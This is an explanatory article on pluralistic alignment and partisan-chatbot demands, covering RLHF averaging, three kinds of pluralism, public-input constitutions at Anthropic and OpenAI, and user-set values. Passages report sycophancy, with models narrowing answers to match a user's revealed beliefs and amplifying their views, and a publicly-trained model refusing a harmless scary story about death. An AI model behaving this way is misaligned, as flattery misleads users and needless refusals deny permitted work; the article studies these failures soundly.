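# Pluralistic alignment and user-set values as answers to demands for partisan chatbots

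## The demand for partisan chatbots and three ways to reflect many values

Pluralistic alignment is the practice of designing an AI model to serve people with differing values rather than fitting it to one averaged set of preferences. The phrase comes from research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, where "alignment" means getting a model to behave as people want. People want different things, so somebody has to decide whose wishes count, and users notice that decision most in politics. A person who finds a chatbot slanted can ask for one that shares their views, and some companies now offer one. Developers and researchers have proposed other answers: models that present or reproduce many views, shared rules that the public helps to write, and settings that let each user choose a chatbot's values within limits.

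### The complaint and the market it created

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by early 2023 American conservatives were sharing examples of what they called a "woke" chatbot. In the best-known example, it wrote an admiring poem about Joe Biden but declined to write one about Donald Trump. OpenAI promised, among other things, to let users customize the chatbot, while others built rivals. Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) launched Grok in late 2023, and Musk has promoted it as "truth-seeking" and anti-"woke", according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Gab, a right-wing social media platform, offers a model called Arya, which it describes as "built with Christian values and conservative principles".

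In July 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), turned the complaint into federal purchasing policy. It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, which it describes as "neutral, nonpartisan tools". It does not regulate the private market. Its examples of bias include an image generator that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers. Under the order, developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the end user prompts those judgments or has ready access to them. On a plain reading, a chatbot that is neutral by default and partisan on request would pass.

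Democrats had the opposite worry, that the order would tilt AI to the right, Schaul (2026) reported in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, a Washington Post audit of six models. The Post queried the models through their developer interfaces, with no personalization and a limit of 30 words per answer. According to AInauten's summary of the audit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave arguments from both sides in more than 90 percent. The Decoder reported that Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model but still gave exclusively left-leaning ones more often. Arya gave a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one. The test probably overstates one-sidedness, because 30 words leave little room for a balanced answer, but customers who choose Arya for its politics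 may still not be getting the politics they expect.

A blunter test in October 2026 gave a very different picture of Grok. Convovo, a research studio under the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92 percent of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97 percent. Local opinion made little difference to GPT, which picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts. OpenAI objected that the developer interface does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT, and the consumer apps did decline to answer. *Grok Chooses Republicans and OpenAI Chooses Democrats* (Syzov, 2026), a report in Ukrainian, recounts that Parikh later got similar recommendations from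 those apps with simple prompts. The percentages therefore describe how the models answer when pressed, which few voters do, but they show that two leading models can split almost perfectly along party lines when made to choose.

### How training on ratings produces an average

Part of the explanation is how companies finish training a chatbot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices with a score, and the chatbot then learns to write answers that score highly. Each answer gets a single score, even when people disagree about it. The scores reflect the raters' average preference, and optimization exaggerates whichever side that average favors. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer an answer that favors stricter gun laws and 40 percent prefer one that opposes them,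 or odds of 1.5 to 1. In the idealized mathematics, training multiplies the chatbot's starting odds by 1.5 raised to the power 1/β, where β is the strength of a penalty for straying from the original model. If β is 0.1, a chatbot that was evenly split before training will give the majority's answer about 58 times as often as the other.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that this procedure treats human variation as noise when it is information. They propose three precise senses in which a model could be pluralistic. A question about guns shows how much the three differ. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked Americans whether the government should tighten gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights, and found six distinct viewpoints. About 61 percent of participants wanted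 stricter laws to reduce violence, about 5 percent accepted some regulation while affirming gun rights, and the remaining third or so were divided among four other views.

### Overton pluralism: every reasonable view

Overton pluralism means answering a contested question with the whole range of reasonable views. The name comes from the "Overton window", the political science term for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. For a question x, the window W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers, and a model M is Overton-pluralistic when M(x) = W(x), meaning it gives every answer in the window and no others.

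On guns, such a model would lay out all six positions. A user who regards gun ownership as a basic right would find that view stated fairly alongside the other five, with no judgment about which is right. That might satisfy someone who complains that chatbots leave out their views, but it offers little to someone who wants a chatbot to take their side.

The weak point is the word "reasonable". If the window is too wide, the model presents a poorly supported claim as equal to a well supported one. This could happen with gun policy, where part of the argument is about how particular laws affect death rates, which is a factual question. It would help if the model stated how strong the support is for each view, but Sorensen and colleagues note that the models of 2024 were bad at this. Someone also has to decide which views the window includes. The definition gives no number for "significant swaths",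 so the 5 percent with a mixed position could be included or left out. It also lets a developer remove answers on other grounds, such as safety. Users who already distrust the developer have little reason to accept its decisions about what to include.

### Steerable pluralism: the view the user names

Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from whichever permitted perspective someone tells the model to take. Formally, A is the set of permitted attributes, which might be values, schools of thought or groups of people. Given a question x and an attribute a in A, the response M(x, a) must be consistent with a or follow from it. If asked to answer as a defender of broad gun rights, the model would argue from self-defense and the constitutional text and could leave out the other five views. Of the three kinds of pluralism, this comes closest to what a partisan user is asking for.

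Current models can already do a rough version of this. Researchers collected about 148,000 texts from six models on 107 Swedish political issues and found that the models largely complied when told to argue for or against a proposal, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). But a model that complies may still misrepresent the group it is told to speak for. Told to answer as "a conservative", it may oppose every restriction on guns, though many conservatives favor background checks. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) propose a check for such stereotyping. It measures the gap between the model's ordinary answers and the answers that real members of the group gave in a survey, then subtracts the gap that remains after steering. A positive result means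 that the model moved toward the actual group, while a caricature can differ greatly from the model's ordinary answers and still score below zero. They add that steering should not change answers to questions on which the groups barely differ.

Someone must also choose which perspectives to include in A. Almost everyone would exclude hate speech, but beyond that the choice is itself political, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that it can be as arbitrary as the choice of reasonable answers.

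### Distributional pluralism: views in proportion

Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population gives it. If the population is the participants in the gun survey, a model that answered the question 100 times would answer in favor of stricter laws about 61 times, take the mixed position about 5 times and spread the other 34 answers over the remaining views. But an individual user asks once and gets only one of those answers. For a supporter of gun rights, it will usually be the answer they were complaining about, so this approach seems unlikely to remedy partisan grievances. It is better suited to research, such as testing a survey on a simulated public before paying to survey real people.

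The target population also has to be chosen, since American adults, Texans and gun owners would each give the model different proportions to match. Even a model that matches the national figures perfectly can be badly wrong about groups within the country. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case in which two groups of equal size choose option A at rates of 80 and 20 percent, and a model reverses the two rates. Its overall figure is still 50 percent, the same as the public's. If the groups were political parties, the model would match the national figure while attributing each party's opinions to the other.

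One model may not be able to satisfy all three definitions. An Overton answer to the gun question contains six views at once. Almost no survey respondent answers that way, so a model that always did would fail to match how often the public expresses each view. A model that matched those frequencies would omit five of the six views each time. Steering is easier to combine with either approach because it applies only when someone names a perspective. A product could give the full range by default and a single viewpoint on request, as long as its makers treat these as different behaviors and test them separately.

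### What happened when researchers measured it

Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether alignment training had been making models less representative. They took 741 questions that surveys had put to people in both the United States and Japan, and compared the human percentages with the probabilities that each model assigned to the answer options, before and after alignment training. Their measure was the Jensen-Shannon distance. To compute it for two distributions P and Q, one averages them into a midpoint M, measures how far each lies from that midpoint with a quantity called the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL), and takes the square root of the mean:

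√(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)), where M = ½(P + Q)

Identical distributions score 0 and, with logarithms in base 2, distributions with no answer in common score 1.

Alignment training increased the distance between the model's answers and Americans' answers from 0.37 to 0.53 for Meta's LLaMA2-13B and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma-7B. The American and Japanese publics were 0.26 apart, so both models were further from Americans than the Japanese were even before alignment training. GPT-3's distance rose only from 0.40 to 0.42, but its two versions may not have been the same model before and after alignment training.

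A control in the same paper suggests that these numbers may not reflect a political shift. The researchers shuffled the labels on each model's answers, which removes any information about which answer the model favored and keeps only how spread out its probabilities were. All the distances grew, but the difference between the models before and after alignment stayed at 0.16 for both LLaMA2-13B and Gemma-7B. Most or all of the rise could therefore come from the aligned models concentrating their probability on one or two options. That is still a loss for anyone in the minority, but it isn't by itself a sign of left-wing training.

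These models are now old. In a later paper, *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) looked at open-ended answers and attributed most of the apparent loss of diversity to aligned models dropping irrelevant material and writing longer responses that combine what an unaligned model would have spread over several. On their account, alignment trades distributional pluralism for Overton pluralism.

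Developers can also train a model directly to match the distribution of people's answers. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a very small model, Llama-3.2 1B, on the percentage of people who chose each answer in American opinion surveys. The paper uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn one distribution into the other. Its values are therefore not comparable with the Jensen-Shannon figures. On questions not used in training, fine-tuning reduced the mean distance from 0.22 to 0.13. Flattening the original model's probabilities was enough to reduce it to 0.17, which again suggests that overconcentration is much of the problem. However, the survey-trained model did worse on a general knowledge test, and a version trained on answers from the game show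 *Family Feud* told jokes without punchlines.

Coverage of views is harder to measure, because researchers first have to find out what the views are. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had 1,208 Americans write their own opinions, vote on one another's statements and rate from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented their views. An algorithm grouped people by their votes, and each group stood for a viewpoint. A model covered a viewpoint if its answer got an average rating of at least 4 from that group. The model's OvertonScore is the share of viewpoints it covered, averaged over 60 questions. The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1.0. On the gun question, seven of the eight covered none of the six viewpoints, while OpenAI's o4-mini covered two, the majority view and the mixed position.

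The scale is harsh because it gives every viewpoint equal weight, and with only about 60 people answering each question, some viewpoints belong to a single participant. But weighting each group by its size raises the average only to 0.48, so many people still did not see their views reflected in the answers.

Balance between two sides is a poor guide to coverage. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues used an automated judge to score newer models' coverage on the political questions, Gemini 3 Pro came last, at 0.19, and Grok 4 did comparatively well, at 0.35. The next version of Gemini reliably gave both sides in the Washington Post's audit. The two tests differ in format, so this comparison is only suggestive, but political questions in the survey had as many as 19 groups of opinion, and a two-sided answer cannot represent them all. Across seven models, those with higher coverage also tended to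 seem more slanted to people (a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality), though seven models are too few for a firm conclusion. If the pattern holds, a developer that trains for the appearance of neutrality, which is roughly what the federal order rewards, could end up representing fewer people.

The range of views in a model's answer also depends on what users reveal about their own beliefs. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compares models' open-ended answers with claims people made in real online discussions, and finds that coverage of those claims falls systematically once a user's own belief is revealed. The paper attributes this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A user who mentions supporting gun rights may get a narrower answer than one who doesn't share a view, without asking for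 one.

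## Writing one set of rules with public input

In every kind of pluralistic alignment, someone has to decide which views are reasonable or which perspectives a model may take, and that has usually been the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI have both experimented with asking the public. Everyone would still use a chatbot that follows the same rules, but people outside the company would help to write them. The hope is that users who think the process was fair will accept rules they wouldn't have chosen. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) take this idea from the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that developers should look for principles that people widely consider fair instead of trying to program in the one true moral theory.

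### How a thousand Americans drafted a constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude chatbots with a method called Constitutional AI, which uses a written list of principles, called a constitution, to shape a model's behavior. For each prompt in a large collection, a grader model compares two responses and picks the one that better fits a given principle. These choices replace many of the human ratings of harmful answers that training would otherwise need. Because the principles are in plain English, people with no technical training can write them. Anthropic's own employees had written the constitution Claude used in 2023. That year the company and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organization that works on public participation in AI, set out to learn what principles the public would write.

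They recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company and matched the sample to the population by age, gender, income and geography, but not by party. Participants had to have recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. Pilot rounds without that requirement had produced many confused and off-topic submissions.

The participants used Polis, an open-source platform for large online consultations. People on Polis vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own, but they don't reply to one another. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples and asked each person to cast 30 votes before adding any. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 per person, so each person voted on only a small fraction of what the others had written.

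CIP then moderated the statements and kept 275, about a quarter. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant statements, and requests that training could not fulfill, such as one that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing. Anthropic lists such decisions in its blog post on the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, and concedes that "reasonable people can disagree" with them.

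Next, software used each participant's votes to place them on a two-dimensional map, then grouped people who were close together. This produced two opinion groups. The software used only votes on rules for a chatbot, so the groups don't necessarily correspond to Democrats and Republicans.

### Choosing statements that both groups accept

To choose among the 275 statements, the researchers used group-aware consensus (GAC), a score that multiplies the rates at which each opinion group agrees with a statement. For a statement s and a set of groups G:

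GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s), multiplied over every group g in G

The score runs from 0, when nobody in at least one group agrees, to 1, when everybody in every group does. If 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the effective cutoff of 0.723. If both groups agreed at the same rate, each would need just over 85 percent agreement for the statement to pass.

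The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution, then went down the list of public statements from the highest score until they had 95 as well. They did this to keep the two documents comparable and to reduce the risk that training would fail. As a result, the length of the company's document, not a judgment about how much agreement a rule ought to have, determined how contested a public rule could be. The median statement scored 0.70, so more than half fell below the cutoff.

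The score can differ a lot from a simple majority vote. Suppose one group makes up 70 percent of participants and 95 percent of its members support a statement, while only 40 percent of the other group do. Overall support is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 78.5 percent, which would win almost any referendum, but the group-aware score is 0.95 × 0.4, or 0.38. Group size doesn't affect the score. With this cutoff, either group could block a statement by itself if fewer than 72.3 percent of its members agreed, and passing lowers the score as much as disagreeing does.

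This is real protection for a political minority, whose opponents can't write the chatbot's rules just by outnumbering it. The price is that the most contested statements drop out. One statement would have had the AI put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another would have had it put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither had enough support across the two groups, so the constitution takes no position on one of the oldest arguments in politics. The researchers had written both as examples. They had marked eight of their 21 examples as potentially controversial, including ones on free speech, marginalized communities and historical injustice, and only the one about conspiracy theories has a close counterpart in the final document. (A statement against training AI on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion failed for a simpler reason, which is that too few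 participants agreed with it.)

The researchers then merged overlapping statements and reworded them as instructions to the grader, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Merging also involved a judgment about fairness, because it gave less weight to ideas that many people had raised independently. Ten statements about bias and objectivity, for instance, became four. Anthropic acknowledged that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have better preserved majority opinion. The company published the finished document as *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*. It has 75 principles, compared with 58 in the company's own constitution.

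### What the public constitution changed

About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlap. The public's version puts more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often describes behavior to encourage than behavior to avoid. Huang and colleagues trained two small models, identical except for their constitutions, to find out whether these differences mattered.

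The public model applied some principles very literally. One public principle favors the response that is "least scary", and the model declined to tell a scary story about death, which the model trained on Anthropic's constitution told. On a test of whether models fall back on stereotypes when a question leaves out information, the public model showed less bias than the other model on all nine social dimensions, including age, race, religion and disability. The two models scored about the same on tests of ability. The public model got 72.3 percent on a broad language and knowledge test and 85.6 percent on grade-school math, compared with 72.4 and 85.2 percent for the other model.

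The political results were disappointing. The researchers compared the models' answers to opinion survey questions with those of Americans from "very conservative" to "very liberal". Both models were somewhat closer to liberals, and the public constitution made no measurable difference to that balance, despite its principles about impartiality. It did lower the public model's resemblance to every political group by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion, which makes its answers less like people's. It could be more forthcoming on factual controversies. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it wasn't, while the other model declined to take a view.

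This is weak evidence that public rules can't change a model's politics. The researchers trained both models on the same set of prompts. Anthropic later said this was likely a mistake, because some of the public's principles may have had little to do with those prompts. The researchers also had no direct test of whether either model followed its constitution.

Still, the experiment offers little to someone who wants a partisan chatbot. One public principle favors "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation", which is close to Overton pluralism. So a broad sample of Americans, and not only the developer, preferred a chatbot that doesn't take sides. Someone who wanted a partisan one instead gets some protection against rules written by their opponents, and perhaps a chatbot that more often refuses to discuss its opinions.

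The procedure could also produce partisan chatbots, because someone has to choose who takes part. CIP hoped that communities around the world would use similar techniques to train models suited to their own cultures and needs, and Anthropic's policy memo *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) lists tailoring to specific communities among the method's benefits. A company that recruited only conservatives, or only progressives, could follow every step above and still end up with a partisan constitution.

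### OpenAI's experiments with democratic input

In 2023 OpenAI announced a program called Democratic Inputs to AI, which gave $100,000 to each of ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to build and test ways for the public to set rules for AI. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes what the teams learned.

The most encouraging result on partisanship came from a team called Collective Dialogues, which worked with American participants on guidelines for how AI assistants should handle difficult subjects, including vaccine information. Every resulting guideline had over 72 percent support among Democrats, among Republicans and among independents. Anthropic used a different measure, group-aware consensus, which multiplies the groups' levels of support together. A guideline with exactly 72 percent support in all three groups would score 0.72 × 0.72 × 0.72, or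 about 0.37, because the product shrinks with each added group. A claim of "cross-party consensus" therefore means little without knowing how many groups there were and what counted as passing.

The same team also found that every session included a small group who felt strongly that it was wrong to restrict what an AI assistant may answer, whatever the subject. Majority voting produced rules they strongly disliked. They are plausible customers for a rival chatbot that advertises fewer restrictions. Group-aware consensus might not have helped them either, since it protects only the groups that the software detects. If 5 percent of participants hold an intense view but vote like everyone else on other questions, the software could group them into a larger cluster.

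Other teams looked for ways around this. Inclusive.AI gave participants tokens to spread across statements to show how strongly they felt. Participants considered methods more democratic and fair when those methods registered strength of feeling and gave everyone an equal say. Generative Social Choice used mathematical methods to pick a few positions that together represent the range of opinion, rather than a single verdict. That is fairer to minorities, but a developer who needs one rule still has to choose among the positions.

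Two other problems affect any such exercise. First, many teams found that opinions changed frequently, even from day to day, so a constitution based on one week's votes could soon be out of date. Second, recruitment was skewed. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists tended to be more supportive of how models behave. Most teams had serious trouble reaching people with limited access to technology. Anthropic's requirement that participants already know something about generative AI may have skewed its sample similarly, though nobody seems to have checked.

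### What OpenAI did with the answers

After the grants, OpenAI set up a Collective Alignment team to feed public input into its models. The team's main test so far concerned the Model Spec, the public document in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports on a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States.

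Each participant read between 5 and 20 prompts on value-laden subjects, ranked four possible responses to each one and explained the ranking. Participants did not comment on the Model Spec itself. Instead, a reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

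The 80 percent figure may overstate how well the Spec matches people's preferences. OpenAI chose the prompts, and it notes that the model doing the ranking had been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement could therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec.

Researchers looked for patterns in the disagreements, partly by hand and partly with another model, and turned them into proposed changes for internal review. OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a vendor's summary of the report, sets out the results:

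| Proposal | Decision | Reason or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Adopted, as a clarification | Allowed whatever the topic, politician or party, unless it exploits personal or demographic traits to manipulate people |
| More tailored political content | Declined | Risk of large-scale political targeting of individuals |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Needs more research and safeguards, though OpenAI supports the idea in principle |

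The change OpenAI adopted helps partisans somewhat, because the clarified rule lets supporters of any candidate ask for a speech promoting that candidate to the general public. But it covers only what the chatbot writes for users to show other people, so it doesn't help someone who objects to the chatbot's own answers on abortion or guns. The change was also modest, since OpenAI uses "clarification" for proposals that already fit the Spec's principles. Many participants wanted something new on tailored political content, and OpenAI declined.

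OpenAI had a decent argument for refusing. Participants compared responses to one prompt at a time, and the study didn't ask them to consider wider social effects. A message aimed at a particular kind of voter can look harmless alone but be much more worrying when a campaign sends millions, each adapted to its recipient. People ranking a few answers to a single request can't easily weigh that. But OpenAI had designed the study this way, and then cited its limits as a reason for caution about larger changes.

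The same team looked more closely at the disagreements in a follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which published the criteria participants had used to judge responses, such as "cite evidence" or "avoid moral commentary", with ratings from −10 to 10. One version of the dataset keeps all the usable criteria, including contradictory ones. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated and compatible criteria for each prompt, and the researchers warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. On whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, the average participant wanted arguments for and against, and rated a criterion that called for a clear, one-sided stance negatively. The shorter version therefore leaves out the preference of any participants who wanted a one-sided answer.

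The researchers then tested the criteria on new responses to 140 of the prompts. Scores based on the criteria ordered pairs of responses the same way as the participants' combined ranking about 75 percent of the time. They matched individual participants' rankings only a little over 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Part of the difference is noise that averaging removes, but part is surely that people want different things. Shared criteria can therefore describe a crowd fairly well but still predict any one person's preferences poorly.

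### Who has the last word

Neither company appears to have committed to adopting what the public decides. OpenAI said in its 2025 report that proposals were less likely to succeed if they affected higher levels of the Model Spec's hierarchy, which contain the rules users can't override. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, and a broad group from across the company approves the final text. Public feedback is one of several sources of ideas, and people outside the company have no vote. This is in tension with a principle in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) that "humanity should be in control" of both how AI is used and how its behavior is shaped.

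Anthropic's public constitution had a small influence on a released model. *The Claude 3 Model Family*, the technical document for the models Anthropic announced in March 2024, reports that the company added one principle from the exercise to Claude's constitution. The principle concerns being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic had published most of the other principles in May 2023. The document doesn't attribute any change to the public's emphasis on balance, which matters more to the dispute about political bias. Anthropic has kept the constitutional approach since then, and describes Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, as trained to behave in line with the values in Claude's constitution.

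The obvious objection is that this is consultation rather than democracy, because the company picks the participants, the prompts and the cutoff, and then decides which results to use. People who already think the company is biased have to trust it at each of these steps, and most Americans don't seem inclined to. Anthropic (2026) published a survey of 51,993 Americans, conducted in late 2025, in which only 15 percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. That was the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, below the federal government at 20 percent and far below independent experts at 43 percent. The questions were about AI policy in general, not what Anthropic should put in Claude's constitution, but the results suggest that a company's own consultation starts with very little public trust.

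It is less clear who should decide instead. In the same survey, 71 percent wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans. But people can support regulation without trusting the party in power to define political neutrality, and the 2025 executive order on "woke AI" made Democrats worry about a tilt to the right. A binding vote would have problems too. A thousand people recruited online, whose opinions may shift within days, have a weak claim to set rules for everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude, and they wouldn't be liable if a rule caused harm.

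A company could partly meet the objection without handing over every decision. It could announce before a consultation which rules are open to change, commit to adopting proposals that pass a stated threshold, and let an outside body choose the participants and questions. Neither company has gone that far, though both have published their data, and OpenAI gave reasons for the main proposals it turned down. Even with these measures, people in the minority would be using a chatbot that follows other people's rules. OpenAI acknowledges that on some questions "no single default will satisfy everyone", and suggests that future work could define several defaults, each reflecting a different set of values.

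## Letting each user set a chatbot's values within limits

If no single default will satisfy everyone, a company can let users change it. OpenAI proposed this in February 2023, a few months after complaints about ChatGPT's politics began. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) accepts that many of the complaints were valid and sets out a three-part plan.

The first was to improve ChatGPT's default behavior. OpenAI's guidelines already told the people who rated answers not to favor any political group, and the company called any remaining biases "bugs, not features". The second was to let users define their AI's values "within broad bounds", even if other people, including OpenAI, strongly disagreed with the resulting answers. The third was to seek public input on the defaults and the bounds, which led to the Democratic Inputs grants later that year.

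OpenAI said it would break its charter's promise to "avoid undue concentration of power" if it set every limit by itself or built one system for everybody. But it warned that extreme customization could help malicious users and produce "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs".

### Altman's argument for user control

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the idea in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

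1. No single model will ever seem unbiased to everyone.
2. Society as a whole can agree only on very broad bounds for AI.
3. So users should get detailed control within those bounds.

The first premise is almost certainly true, since it takes only one unhappy user. But that doesn't make every complaint a matter of taste. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist, and two coauthors, which found that Republicans and Democrats both perceived a left-leaning bias in language models. If people judged bias only by their own politics, the two parties should have seen opposite slants. Prompting many of the models to be more neutral also led more users to trust their answers. So a company can fix part of the problem by improving the default, without offering settings.

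The evidence on the second premise is mixed. Both opinion groups behind Anthropic's public constitution accepted dozens of fairly specific principles, so they agreed on a good deal more than very broad bounds. But the constitution omitted the most contested statements, and political content was among the main points of disagreement in OpenAI's 2025 survey. People may find it easier to agree on a sensible default than on what a chatbot should refuse to do for a user who wants something other than that default.

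Even if both premises are true, Altman's conclusion depends on a third, that what a chatbot tells one person is mostly that person's business. That is often true, but some people object to what a chatbot tells everyone else. A parent who thinks ChatGPT misleads students about abortion can't solve that problem by changing a setting on their own account. The first two premises are also compatible with a market of rival chatbots, each with its own politics. Altman's argument is a good reason to offer user control, but it doesn't show that control would end the dispute.

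### How a setting reaches an answer

Changing a setting changes the text the model reads, without retraining the model. Each time a user sends a message, ChatGPT's software assembles this text, and the model writes its answer as a continuation of it. The text can include OpenAI's instructions, custom instructions that the user wrote once in a settings menu, the current conversation, and memory, which is information kept from earlier conversations. Two users with opposite politics can therefore use the same model with different text in front of their questions.

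OpenAI's *The power of personalized AI* (2025) describes settings for the traits a user wants ChatGPT to have, how it should talk and any rules it should follow. A January 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions menu options for style, tone, warmth and emoji use. These menus control how ChatGPT sounds, so a user who wants a particular political viewpoint has to write it out.

Instructions from different sources can conflict, so OpenAI trains its models to rank them. The Model Spec assigns each principle to one of five levels, which 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains:

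| Level | Who can change the principle |
|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, through any instruction in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI, according to the product or the user's age |
| Developer | Companies that build products on OpenAI's models |
| User | The user, by asking explicitly |
| Guideline | Anyone, even implicitly, if the context makes the preference clear |

A custom instruction to ignore a root rule should therefore have no effect, while a request for blunter answers should work immediately. But the model learned this ranking in training and can get it wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

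User-set values are values or viewpoints that a user deliberately tells a chatbot to adopt. Inferred personalization means changes a chatbot makes, without being asked, based on what it has stored or inferred about a user. If someone writes "I'm a libertarian, so answer from that point of view", that is a user-set value, even if ChatGPT stores it in memory. If ChatGPT has stored that someone hunts and goes to church, and starts giving more conservative answers, that is inferred personalization. The model receives both as text, so it can tell them apart only if the stored note makes clear where the information came from and the model has been trained to treat the two differently.

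### What a conservative or progressive setting would change

Suppose one user asks for a conservative assistant and another for a progressive one, and both then ask whether Congress should raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. In 2021 the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office estimated that doing so by 2025 would cost 1.4 million jobs and lift 900,000 people out of poverty. The setting could affect four things:

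| What changes | Conservative assistant | Progressive assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Talks about small businesses and local decisions | Talks about working families and fairness |
| Emphasis | Leads with the lost jobs | Leads with the fall in poverty |
| Opinion | Argues against the increase | Argues for it |
| Fact | Reports the same estimate | Reports the same estimate |

Changes of tone are fairly harmless, and a partisan user has openly asked for the changes of opinion. Changes of emphasis are harder to judge, because each assistant could leave out the number that supports the other side without writing anything false. A user might then think that economists had found only costs, or only benefits.

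OpenAI's rules let a chatbot adapt its tone without being asked. Objectivity, which covers both emphasis and opinion, is a user-level default, so changing it requires an explicit instruction.

OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* says its personalization controls "don't change the facts" but help tailor how ChatGPT communicates them. Yet in its March 2026 explanation of the Model Spec, OpenAI listed truthfulness, alongside objectivity, as a default that users can explicitly override. It added that making users ask for "a different factual stance" keeps the change transparent. Allowing this override is sensible for a novel or a debate exercise, where the user knows the answer is one-sided or untrue, but riskier for a standing political setting. A user who once wrote "never tell me the 2020 election was fair" may have forgotten that explicit instruction when asking a sincere question months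 later. A safer rule would let a standing setting change emphasis and opinion, but require a fresh request before the chatbot departs from the facts.

### From "by design" to the 2026 Model Spec

In January 2025 OpenAI wrote that one user's customized ChatGPT may respond very differently from another's, and that this is "very much by design". In the same post, OpenAI promised that ChatGPT would be as politically unbiased as possible by default. A month later, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) restated the company's commitment to customizability and to letting people explore and debate ideas "without arbitrary restrictions".

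By October 2025 the company was trying to stop ChatGPT from echoing users' politics. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, each topic with five versions that range from angrily liberal through neutral to angrily conservative. One version on immigration asserts that the country "is being invaded" and asks why the US doesn't use the military at the border. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, then graded the answers for five kinds of bias:

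- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's viewpoint
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when the user hadn't asked for a one-sided answer
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

The model could match the user's tone, but its reasoning, coverage and facts were supposed to stay the same whatever the slant of the question.

The two policies are compatible, though this looks like a retreat from "by design". A user who asks an angry question reveals something about their politics but hasn't requested a partisan answer, so a chatbot that takes their side is personalizing its answer based on an inference. OpenAI's test does not count a one-sided answer as biased coverage if the user requested it.

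The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more biased. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. The models showed little bias on neutral questions and a moderate amount on angry ones, with angry liberal questions producing more bias than angry conservative ones.

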